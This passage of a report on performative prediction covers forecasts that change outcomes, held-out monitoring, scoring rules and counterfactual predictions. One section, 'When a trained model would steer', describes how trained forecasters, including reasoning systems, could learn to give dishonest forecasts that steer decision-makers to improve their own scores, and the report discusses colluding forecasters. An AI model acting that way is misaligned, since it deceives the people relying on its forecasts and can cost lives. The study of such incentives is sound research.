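An analyst can also fit a second model that estimates a person's outcome from their features *x* and the forecast *ŷ* they received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "predicting from predictions". If it works, the lender can enter a different forecast and estimate what the outcome would have been.

It often fails because a fixed rule ties the forecast to the features, as described in the section on credit. Suppose a borrower's true risk of default is 0.1*x* + 0.5*ŷ*, where *x* measures debt on a scale from 0 to 1 and *ŷ* is the lender's forecast. Each point on the forecast then adds half a point of risk. If the lender always forecasts 0.2*x*, every borrower's risk is also 0.2*x*. The same data would fit equally well if the forecast had no effect, or if each point on it added a full point of risk.

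Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that three features of a forecasting system can solve this problem:

- Random variation in the forecast gives similar people different forecasts. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy, and in simulations even a little noise was enough.
- The forecasting formula may be more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. If the forecast in the example were 0.2*x*², risk would be 0.1*x* + 0.1*x*², and the size of the curve would reveal the effect of 0.5.
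- Forecasts may come in steps, such as "low" and "high", so that an effect shows up as a jump.

The last two rely on assumptions that the analyst may not be able to check with the data. If debt itself had a curved effect on default, the analyst would wrongly attribute the curve to the forecast. When the forecast moves in steps, the analyst can reliably estimate its effect only near each jump, as in a cutoff comparison, unless the forecast affects everyone equally. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a model gradually instead of trusting estimates for a model very different from the one in use.

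Their tests used census data with simulated reactions to the forecasts. When none of the three conditions held, the second model did worse with the forecast than without it. In a related test in Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues checked whether DEWS scores helped predict graduation once they knew everything else about a student. They could not rule out that the system had no effect.

The method also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption fails if extra patrols push crime into the next district, or if tutoring one student leaves less time for others. Trials that randomise individuals have the same weakness, which is another reason to randomise whole schools or districts.

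### Monitoring after launch

An organisation can learn from a model in use only if it keeps the right records. For each case it should log:

- the features, the score and the version of the model;
- the decision the allocation rule recommended, the decision someone took, and the reason for any override;
- the propensity, if chance played any part;
- the help the person received, and the outcome.

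According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023 without prescribing how schools should respond to a score or systematically recording what they did. Researchers therefore can't tell whether flagged students received no extra help or received help that didn't work.

Before launch, a developer can run the model silently, scoring cases without showing anyone the results. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the plan for a randomised trial of an opioid overdose score in primary care, describes four months of silent testing. Silent testing checks the forecasts while they can't affect outcomes, but its results become outdated as patients and treatments change.

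The hospital can keep the check up to date with a *held-out group*, a small random share of cases whose scores staff never see. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a forecast 40% chance of returning, and the hospital holds out 100 of them. If 40% of the held-out patients return and 15% of the others do, the model and the follow-up it triggers have cut the return rate by 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about five points.

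The held-out group also lets designers build an alarm that accounts for the model's own effect. An ordinary alarm compares the 40% forecast with what happens to the patients whose scores staff can see.

| Held-out patients who return | Other patients who return | Gap seen by an ordinary alarm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | 25 points | Forecast and follow-up are both working |
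| 40% | 30% | 10 points | Follow-up has weakened, or staff are ignoring the score |
| 55% | 30% | 10 points | Patients are sicker, and the forecast is now too low |

The ordinary alarm gives its strongest signal in the first row, when nothing is wrong, and it can't distinguish the second row from the third. In the second, the hospital should check its log of overrides and treatments. In the third, it should retrain the model on the held-out patients, because the forecasts have not changed their outcomes. In Fybish and Susnjak's terms, a change in the held-out group is exogenous, and the difference between the groups shows the model's own effect.

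A hospital without a held-out group can use an effect measured in an earlier trial. If follow-up cuts returns by 25 percentage points and 80% of flagged patients receive it, the expected return rate is 40% − 0.8 × 25, or 20%, and the alarm should sound when the actual rate strays from 20%. This fails if follow-up has become less effective since the trial. A held-out group of only 100 patients has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the alarm would miss a gradual change for some time.

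Rodemann and colleagues describe a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. Held-out groups also help with this trade-off, because they provide a sample that has not responded to the predictions.

### What experiments cost, and what ignorance costs

In this example, withholding follow-up from the held-out patients leads to about 25 extra readmissions a year. That may be acceptable while nobody knows whether follow-up works, but it is hard to defend once it is known to work. The hospital could then shrink the group, or hold out only patients close to the cutoff, who have less to lose.

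Withholding a model from a comparison group can lead to many deaths if the model works. If half of the CONCERN trial's 60,000 patients were in units without the score, and the score accounted for the whole difference in deaths, about 120 patients in those units died who would have lived with it. But nobody knew beforehand that the score would help, and earlier warning systems had produced mixed results. If hospitals had adopted a harmful model without a comparison group, its accuracy might have risen as patients died, as in the radiotherapy example. An independent committee can check results during a trial and stop it early if one group is clearly doing worse.

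A lottery does the least harm where the resource is already scarce. If nurses can follow up only 100 of 150 patients with nearly the same forecast, 50 will go without however the hospital chooses. Drawing lots among the 150 doesn't reduce the number who get follow-up, and it lets the hospital fairly compare those who got it with those who didn't.

Exploration in lending puts money at risk. On loans of $1,000 at 15% interest, 100 random approvals would lose the lender $13,750 if 25% of borrowers defaulted. If the true default rate is 12%, the lender makes $12 a loan on average, so refusing all 1,000 applicants forgoes $12,000 each time. Under the point values Liu and colleagues assumed, a loan would raise a borrower's credit score by an expected 48 points if their risk of default is 12%, and by about 19 if it is 25%. But borrowers who default lose points and still owe the debt, which is a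 reason to keep exploratory loans small.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation of lenders currently prevents anyone from studying fully random interest rates. The South African lender in Karlan and Zinman's study randomized only discounts, so nobody paid more than usual. In child protection, Grimon and Mills could not test a group in which the algorithm alone decided, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score.

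Trial sites may be the easiest place to explore, because the sponsor bears most of the cost of a site that enrols nobody and patients at a newly opened hospital can still decline to take part. A sponsor that filled two of every 40 places by lottery from the hospitals its model had rejected would put 5% of its sites at risk. After 20 trials, it would have 40 enrolment records from such hospitals.

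## Giving forecasters a reason to be honest

Experiments can measure how a forecast affects outcomes, but they take time, and until then an allocator has to trust whoever supplied the forecast. A common way to encourage honest forecasts is to pay for accuracy. This works well for weather forecasts, but it can backfire when the forecast determines who gets treated.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, which may determine the forecaster's pay. Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, then

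expected squared error = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when *q* is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The second term measures how far the report is from the truth. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects an error of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.25 if they report 50%.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. When the forecast does influence the event, a forecaster can lower the error by moving *p* closer to *q* or by making the event more predictable.

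Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where an honest forecast exists but a dishonest one scores better. In one of their examples, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for how depositors react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. But a forecast of 100%, which makes the probability of a run about 95%, has the lowest expected squared error. That error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%, under which the bank would probably survive.

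If outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, this kind of dishonesty has a limit. For yes-or-no events scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the outcome's sensitivity to the forecast. In the earlier coin example, the best-scoring forecast was 70% and the sensitivity was 0.25, so the limit is five percentage points, which equals the gap between the forecast and the resulting 65% probability. In simulations with randomly generated reactions to forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

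They also construct scoring rules that bring the best forecast for a yes-or-no event as close to the truth as desired. These rules are impractical because the reward for accuracy varies so much with the probability being forecast. A forecaster might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit forecasts.

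### The intensive-care unit

When a cutoff determines who gets care, the forecast that scores best can lead to more deaths. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast mortality is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it.

| Forecast mortality | Extra care | Actual mortality | Expected squared error |
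|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

As with the follow-up cutoff described earlier, no forecast comes true. The forecast with the lowest error is 70%, the closest a forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. If the forecaster gives 70%, 90 out of every 100 such patients die instead of 20. A forecast of 90% is the most useful for the patients but has the worst score in the table.

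### One forecast for each action

The unit could instead ask for two counterfactual predictions of mortality, one with extra care and one without it. Both can be correct, at 20% and 90%, whatever the unit decides. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It would fail if, for example, a bleak forecast also led nurses to check on a patient less often. The description of each action therefore has to cover everything the staff might do differently in response to the forecast.

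But the forecaster can still gain by lying. If it reports both figures honestly, the unit gives the care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If it instead claims that 95% of patients would die with the care, the unit withholds it. The unit then checks only the honest forecast of 90% mortality without the care, and the expected squared error falls to 0.09. Nobody tests the false claim, because no patient gets the care. This is a form of the steering described earlier.

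Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. In their example, one action has a 50% chance of success and the other a 25% chance, and the decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast chance of success. An honest forecaster expects a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the better action gets the decision-maker to take the worse one, and expects an error of 0.19.

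Their theorem concerns *symmetric* scoring rules, which treat all actions and outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any score. No symmetric rule can both give a single forecaster a strict reason to be honest about the chosen action and let the decision-maker always choose the best action.

To see why when there are two outcomes, suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 25% or 75%. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who knows which it is must score better on average than one who doesn't and reports 50%. A symmetric rule gives honest forecasts of 25% and 75% the same expected score, so each must score better on average than an honest forecast of 50%. Under any rule with both properties, a forecaster therefore prefers the decision-maker to take an action with a 25% chance of success over one with a 50% chance.

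### Choosing partly at random

One solution is for the decision-maker to give every action some chance of being chosen. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide each score by the probability of the action taken. A lender can use the same inverse weighting to learn from exploratory loans.

Suppose the intensive-care unit follows the better forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite the other 5%. Errors on the unlikely action count 20 times as much as before but occur only one time in 20. The forecaster's expected weighted error is the sum of the errors for the two actions, 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, whichever the unit prefers. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the unit's choice, and claiming 95% mortality with care raises the total to 0.81.

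An intensive care unit can't do this, because if it withheld the care from 50 of every 1,000 patients, 35 more of them would die. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who never takes some action cannot make forecasters strictly prefer honesty about it. If two forecasters disagreed only about that action, no outcome would give evidence for one forecast over the other, so no payment could reward both for telling the truth.

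Making the random choice rarer protects patients but makes the payments more extreme. If its probability were one in 1,000, an error on an untreated patient would count 1,000 times as much, and the decision-maker's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking an action they believe is terrible, and may not know exactly how likely they would be to take it. Randomising is more reasonable where mistakes do less harm, as in choosing trial sites.

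### Paying for results

A decision-maker could instead pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that this amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the decision-maker's project.

Suppose the intensive-care unit offers 99 shares in each patient, one at each price from 1 to 99 cents. Each share pays $1 if the patient survives. The forecaster recommends an action and then buys shares. With the extra care, 80% of patients survive, so a share is worth 80 cents on average, and the forecaster buys every share priced below that for an expected profit of $31.60. Without the care, 10% survive and the expected profit is 45 cents. The forecaster therefore recommends the care, and the number of shares it buys shows the survival rate it expects. This doesn't contradict the 2010 theorem, because the payment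 treats survival and death differently.

The method reveals only the best action and its expected value. If the unit cares about disability as well as survival, it must combine them into a single measure of value, and the forecaster has no strict incentive to say how much of the total comes from each. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any extra reward for accuracy about such details can lead the forecaster to recommend a more predictable action over a better one. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem when the decision-maker knows that the best action beats the others by at least some minimum amount, because an accuracy bonus smaller than that amount can't change the recommendation.

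Hudson's main objection is that people find it hard to specify everything they value. A forecaster paid for each survivor has no reason to mention that a treatment leaves survivors in severe pain. The unit could judge each result afterwards instead of specifying its values in advance, but the forecaster could then profit by influencing the judge.

Boeken and colleagues also propose a way to keep paying for accuracy without rewarding predictability. The decision-maker scores a group of similar cases together and removes the part of the error that comes from chance. For *n* patients who received the same care, the penalty is

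(observed rate − forecast)² − observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/(*n* − 1)

If the forecast is 20% and 24 of 100 patients die, the penalty is the squared gap of 0.0016 minus the 0.0018 expected from chance, or about zero. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero whichever action the unit takes, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering patients away from care. But a forecaster who does so is not penalized either, because the false claim about the care still goes untested when patients don't receive it.

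### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson shows that two forecasters can achieve what the 2010 theorem rules out for one. Both forecast the result of every action, and each is paid for doing better than the other:

score of forecaster *i* = *s*(*i*'s forecast for the action taken) − average of *s* over the other forecasters

Here *s* is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. With two forecasters and squared error, each forecaster's score is the other's squared error minus their own. The scores always add up to zero, so the contest is *zero-sum*.

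Forecasters no longer gain from steering the decision, because a more predictable outcome helps both of them equally. If both are honest, each scores zero whether the patient gets the care (0.16 − 0.16) or not (0.09 − 0.09). Once the unit has chosen an action, a forecaster can't change the rival's error, so they can only improve their score by reducing their own error, which means forecasting honestly.

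The unit also needs a rule for resolving disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster falsely claims 95% mortality with care and the other honestly says 20%, the unit believes the 20% forecast and gives the care. The liar's expected error is 0.72 and the rival's is 0.16, so the liar loses by 0.56. If one forecaster instead falsely claims that only 10% of patients would die without care, the unit withholds it, and the liar loses to an honest rival by 0.64. When each forecaster responds as well as possible to the other, both are honest about the best action and the unit takes it.

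A decision-maker reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several false ones. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging still works if forecasters can form coalitions, or if the decision-maker occasionally leaves a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones create this incentive for honesty, so it is unlikely to arise without deliberate design.

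Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight facts about the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained forecasting networks with a procedure that accounted for how each forecast would change the decision.

The networks trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took. But after some early progress, their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that already steered the decision-maker. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network reduced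 the steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. These results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one of two forecasters knows nothing and always says 50%, and the unit averages their forecasts. The ignorant forecaster's error is always 0.25, so the informed one scores 0.09 by being honest and 0.16 by claiming 95% mortality with care. That claim raises the average forecast with care to 72.5%, above the 70% average without it. The informed forecaster therefore has an incentive to steer again. In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a longer account of the project, Hudson doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have private information.

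Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but they would also make the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that the care is useless, they both score zero and neither corrects the other. Each copy would also have to treat the other's forecast as fixed, even though the two always give the same answer.

Collusion is another risk. Two forecasters can't both raise their scores by cooperating, because the scores add up to zero. But two companies that sell intensive-care equipment might agree to exaggerate its benefits equally. Each would still score zero, and both would sell more equipment.

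### When a trained model would steer

Most of the forecasting models in this report were trained on past cases, whose outcomes are fixed. Changing a forecast during training can't change those outcomes, so the model gets no reward for steering them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training methods which hold outcomes fixed, including repeated retraining, lead to honest forecasts if they converge. These forecasts can still be harmful, as with the lender whose retrained forecasts doubled its default rate, but training did not favour them for their effect on borrowers.

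Hudson describes several ways a model could come to steer anyway. One is search, in which a system compares several possible forecasts and gives the one with the highest predicted score. A regression formula doesn't do this, but a system that reasons about the consequences of its answers might. Hudson considers search the most likely and most dangerous route.

Another is selection among models. Suppose a hospital tries two models in different intensive-care wards and keeps the one with the lower error. The first forecasts 90% mortality for the patients described earlier, so they get the extra care, and the model's squared error is 0.65. The second forecasts 70%, so they don't get the care, and the model's error is 0.13. The hospital keeps the second model, although neither model searched for a way to influence anyone. This seems a more immediate risk than search for the models that allocate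 credit, patrols and medical care today, because organisations routinely compare products by their accuracy in use.

The last route is generalisation. A model trained on past data may learn to produce whatever forecasts score well, and continue to do so when its forecasts can change the outcome. Training on old records can't rule this out, because honest forecasting and score-seeking would produce the same forecasts on those records.

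The evidence for this comes from proofs and simulations. Hudson's experiments show that networks learn to steer when the training procedure rewards it, but they don't test whether ordinary training has the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations calculate the best-scoring forecast directly, without a trained model. Neither study used a model that a hospital, lender or police force relies on.

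### Hospitals that want to be chosen

People and companies respond to incentives, and they often care about the decision as well as their score. For example, a hospital may want to be chosen for a drug trial, and sites often overestimate how many patients they will enrol.

Suppose a drug company opens its trial at any hospital that forecasts at least five patients, and each hospital it opens makes $20,000 however many patients it enrols. A hospital that expects two patients can then make $20,000 by forecasting five. The company could fine hospitals in proportion to the squared difference between forecast and enrolment. If enrolment follows a Poisson distribution, the exaggerating hospital has an average squared difference of 11, of which nine comes from the exaggeration and two from chance. The fine would have to be about $1,820 per unit of squared difference to cancel the gain. But a fine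 that large would drive away good hospitals along with bad ones. An honest hospital that expects ten patients has an average squared difference of ten from chance alone, so it would pay about $18,200 in fines and keep only $1,800.

Rewarding a hospital for accuracy also gives it a reason to stop recruiting once it reaches the number it forecast, because it can affect the outcome through its later actions as well as through the forecast itself.

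*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision, with payments that offset what they would gain or lose from it. For instance, the drug company could pay $20,000 to every hospital it turns down. This would remove the hospitals' reason to exaggerate, but hospitals with no suitable patients would then apply for the money.

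Paying for results is more practical. If each hospital covers its own opening cost of $10,000 and receives $2,000 per patient, it breaks even at five patients. A hospital that expects two patients would lose $6,000, while one that expects ten would make $10,000. The company hardly needs to ask for forecasts, because only hospitals that expect more than five patients have a financial reason to apply. However, small hospitals may be unable to risk $10,000, and those new to research may not know how many patients they can enrol. The company has the fewest records for these hospitals. Payment per patient can also tempt doctors to enrol people who are poorly suited to the trial.

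Some bad forecasts come from lack of effort. A busy investigator may guess instead of searching the hospital's records, and the company can't tell how much work went into the answer. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay experts to gather information when the buyer never learns what it cost them, and derive the payment scheme that limits the buyer's worst-case regret.

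### Consultants and vendors

Outside advisers can have a reason to steer a decision even if they don't care who gets the resource. Chen and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers who pays experts for improving on the current estimates. Those estimates give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who knows that A's true chance is 70% earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will still hire B. If the expert also gets the manager to lower B's estimate below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for correcting A's estimate. A consultant paid for improving a drug company's enrolment forecasts would have the same reason to understate a good hospital's likely enrolment.

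Buyers often judge the vendor of a risk model by the model's hit rate, the share of flagged cases in which the predicted event occurs. Suppose a hospital can offer follow-up care to only 100 patients, and the vendor can flag either of two groups.

| Group flagged | Return rate without follow-up | Return rate with follow-up | Hit rate | Returns prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 15% | 15% | 25 |
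| Second | 35% | 30% | 30% | 5 |

A vendor paid by hit rate does twice as well by flagging the second group, although this prevents only a fifth as many returns. Even if no vendor intends harm, a hospital that renews contracts with whichever vendor has the highest hit rate will tend to keep models that flag patients whom follow-up can't help.

The hospital can avoid this by scoring forecasts on a held-out group of patients, whose care the vendor can't influence. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that honest advice is an adviser's best choice when the outcome used for scoring does not depend on the advice. The hospital could instead pay the vendor according to the number of returns prevented, which it can also estimate with the held-out group. Flagging the first group would then earn five times as much as flagging the second. But a vendor paid this way would have no financial reason to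 flag a patient who is likely to die at home without returning to hospital.

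## Choosing what the predictor should serve

A hospital chooses a goal for its forecasts when it decides whether to pay a vendor for each patient return prevented or only for accuracy. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) compares three views of what makes a forecast good when it helps decide who gets a resource: it comes true, it has the best consequences, or it accurately states what would happen under each option. The paper defends the third view.

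### Two accurate forecasts that mislead

The first case in Genin and Zezulka's *Prediction, Projection and Performativity* is a public employment service that predicts which newly unemployed people will stay out of work for a long time. Caseworkers use the predictions to fill a limited number of training places. According to the paper, Belgium gives priority to people at high risk, while an Austrian scheme aimed help at people with middling prospects and offered little to those with very good or very bad ones. Genin and Zezulka use "hawks" for supporters of the Austrian approach, who want to spend money where it does the most good, and "doves" for those who want to help the worst-off first.

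In an earlier study of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had the most to gain from the best programmes but had been less likely to get into them. Missing out on these programmes was part of the reason their risk was high. This contradicts the hawks' assumption that training does little for people at high risk.

A model fitted to such records mixes two different risks:

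forecast risk = share trained × risk with training + share not trained × risk without training

Suppose one group of workers has a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 35% risk with it. In the past, one in ten got a training place, so the model forecasts 57.5%. In a second group, the risks are 30% and 25%, six in ten got a place, and the forecast is 27%. If a caseworker decides the first group is beyond help and gives all its places to the second, 60% of the first group will stay unemployed. That is close to the forecast, and the new records won't show that training could have cut the figure to 35%.

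The second case comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model of their risk of death predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. Hospitals had been admitting these patients straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the scores to decide who could safely go home, they would have sent home patients with asthma, and more of them would have died, even though the model was accurate and nobody had treated these patients badly in the past.

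Doctors would probably notice the second mistake, because patients with low scores would start dying. The employment service might never notice the first.

### Forecasts that come true

One response is to look for a forecast that is still correct after people act on it. Perdomo's calibration algorithm and Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 proof take this approach.

Zezulka and Genin apply the idea to the patients with asthma. To put numbers on their argument, suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 25% die if sent home. Doctors admit patients in proportion to the forecast, up to all of them at 20% or above. For a forecast *p* of up to 20%, the death rate is then 25% − *p*, so the only correct forecast is 12.5%. With that forecast, doctors admit five-eighths of the patients, and 12.5% die. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, but every patient would get intensive care and only 5%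 would die.

Someone betting on which patients survive would want the 12.5% forecast, but a doctor would not. Zezulka and Genin also object that this approach treats only self-negating predictions as a problem, because once a harmful prediction fulfils itself, the forecaster has no error to correct.

### Forecasts with the best consequences

Forecasters could instead judge a forecast by its effects. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, express this as a choice of loss function, the quantity a model is trained to minimize. Let *y* be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and let *ŷ* be the forecast. The squared error (*ŷ* − *y*)² rewards accuracy, while the loss 1 − *y* rewards only good outcomes, whether or not the forecast was accurate.

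The difference matters for the lender in the section on retraining, whose borrowers default with probability 0.4 + 0.5*p* when it forecasts *p*. Forecasting 100% gave the lowest squared error but raised the default rate to 90%. If a good outcome means repayment, the average of 1 − *y* is the default rate, which is lowest, at 40%, when the lender forecasts 0%.

The lender could also combine the two goals by adding *w* times the default rate to the squared error:

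total loss = 0.4 − 0.3*p* + *w*(0.4 + 0.5*p*)

The best forecast is 100% if *w* is below 0.6 and 0% if *w* is above 0.6. The lender can't learn from its data what *w* should be, yet *w* determines whether 40 or 90 borrowers in every hundred default. The loss also omits the money a lender would lose if it charged the interest rate for a 0% forecast and 40% of borrowers defaulted. FRAMM's weight on diversity is the same kind of choice as *w*.

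Zezulka and Genin have two main objections to steering people with forecasts. One is that it can backfire. In their invented example, modellers want to narrow the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work. They know that caseworkers in Graz reserve training for people at moderate risk, so they label more of the city's unemployed women as moderate. This works until the caseworkers notice the scores have shifted. They suspect the scores are now too low and start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

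The other objection is that somebody has to choose the goal before training the model. Hawks and doves disagree about the goal, and a forecast designed to serve one side can't help them settle the argument. The same objection applies to *decision-focused learning*, which trains a model on the welfare its allocations produce instead of on its forecasting errors. Such a model can distort risk scores so that patients fall clearly above or below a cutoff. Its decisions may be good, but a doctor can't tell from the score whether a patient was a borderline case.

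A more cautious tradition in the philosophy of science holds that forecasters should consider which errors would do the most harm. This is hard to do while the policy is undecided, because women with caring responsibilities would lose training if their risk were overestimated and the hawks won, or if it were underestimated and the doves won. The advice also covers only mistaken forecasts, not harmful ones that come true.

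### How much power a predictor gives its owner

Whoever chooses the loss function gains some control over the people the model scores. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of that control:

*P* = the largest possible average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*_*f*(*u*)

Here *z*(*u*) is person *u*'s data now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the organisation adopted predictor *f*. The average is over everyone, and "largest" means the largest value across all the predictors the organisation could adopt. An investigator chooses which data to measure. For example, the lender whose borrowers default with probability 0.1 + 0.5*p* now forecasts 20%. By changing its forecast, it could lower the default rate from 20% to 10% or raise it to 60%. The larger change is 40 percentage points, which is the lender's performative power over default.

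Hardt and colleagues prove that the accuracy a firm can gain by steering is at most a fixed multiple of *P*, so a firm with little power might as well fit its model to past data. In their models, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor decisions to each person, while competition and good alternatives reduce that power.

Competition takes away firms' power to steer people, which can make outcomes better or worse. Hardt and colleagues show that when many equal firms share a population, their predictors approach the one that is performatively stable for a monopoly, whereas firms that collude choose the performatively optimal one. Among the borrowers with a default risk of 0.4 + 0.5*p*, 80% would default under competition and 90% under collusion. Among those with a risk of 0.1 + 0.5*p*, 20% would default under competition and 10% under collusion.

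Hardt and colleagues wrote about digital platforms, but their reasoning suggests that public agencies have a great deal of performative power. An unemployed person usually can't take their case to a rival employment service, and residents can't choose another police force.

*Performative Paternalism* (2025) describes critics who hold that influencing outcomes is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", because it takes decisions about values away from the people entitled to make them. This objection seems too strong for an employment service, which makes forecasts to improve people's prospects. It applies better to steering that modellers conceal.

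### A forecast for each option

Zezulka and Genin argue that the trouble in both their cases comes from ambiguity. "This patient is at high risk" could mean that the patient is at high risk whatever the doctor does, or only if the doctor does nothing. An ordinary model instead estimates the risk if the doctor treats the patient as doctors usually have. A doctor who reads "low risk with the usual care" as "low risk whatever you do" sends patients with asthma home. A caseworker who makes the same mistake with "high risk" gives up on people whom training would have helped.

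Their remedy is to report a counterfactual prediction for each option, such as a 5% risk of death with intensive care and 25% at home. This could also protect public trust. Fybish and Susnjak point out that when precautions succeed in slowing a pandemic, people may conclude that the forecast was wrong and ignore the next one. They would have less reason to distrust it if it had included the expected outcomes both with and without the precautions.

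Zezulka and Genin propose two tests for a prediction. It is *decision-supportive* if it lets a person accurately judge the options by her own goals and values. It is *discourse-supportive* if it lets everyone in a discussion judge the options by their own values and by each other's.

| Candidate | Risk of long-term unemployment without training | Risk with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
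| Ana | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Ben | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Carla | 50% | 23% | 27 points |

A model trained to find the neediest candidate would rank Ana first, and one trained to find the candidate who benefits most would rank Carla first. Each model is decision-supportive for the side whose goal it was trained to serve. But with the full table, both sides can see that Ben is nearly as needy as Ana and would benefit nearly as much as Carla, so they might agree on him.

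The two sides don't always need to compromise. Zezulka and Genin estimated from the Swiss records that giving places to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gender gap without raising overall long-term unemployment. This won't be true everywhere. They cite Sharma and Wilder, who found in data from randomised trials that the people at highest risk are often not those who benefit most, and that choosing people by estimated benefit usually works better than choosing them by risk.

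Kim and Perdomo proved that a single model can serve many goals. Their *performative omnipredictor* estimates each person's chance of a good outcome under each possible decision. A user then enters any loss function from an agreed list and gets the decision with the lowest expected loss for each person. These decisions are almost as good as those of the best rule in a chosen set, even if one user wants more good outcomes and another wants fewer. Like Perdomo's calibration proof, this one allows outcomes to respond in any way but does not cover people who change their own features to get a better score.

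### Objections to counterfactual predictions

Grote and Buchholz argue for keeping ordinary forecasts because counterfactual predictions are hard to make. Kim and Perdomo's method for training an omnipredictor needs data from decisions made at random, but no hospital could send patients with asthma home at random. The doctor needs to know these patients' risk at home, and past records contain too few who went home to show it. Zezulka and Genin reply that methods for estimating the effects of decisions from ordinary records (covered in the section on measuring what a predictor does) have improved greatly, though they accept that the methods' assumptions need defending in each case. When the records contain too few such patients, a model that gave no figure for care at home would still be safer than one that reported a 5% risk without stating that the figure assumes intensive care.

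A forecast for each option also fails if knowing it changes how attentively staff treat a patient. Zezulka and Genin think such effects are usually small when the people who choose the treatment don't provide it. That may be true of caseworkers who send people on courses, but in a hospital the same doctor may choose the treatment and provide it.

Finally, somebody still has to set priorities. The table does not settle whether Ana, Ben or Carla should get the place, and somebody chose to measure unemployment rather than, say, wages or health. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that algorithms always carry values and that accuracy alone is not enough to judge them. Zezulka and Genin concede that a model can usually estimate only the effects of options that someone has already tried. They claim only that a forecast for each option makes it plain that the outcome depends on a decision.

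### When better forecasts help

All three views assume that forecasts about individuals are worth having. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) questioned this in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. They used a mathematical model to compare choosing people by individual forecasts with choosing them by averages for their school, hospital or neighbourhood. Individual forecasts did better only when inequality between these units was low and the budget was large.

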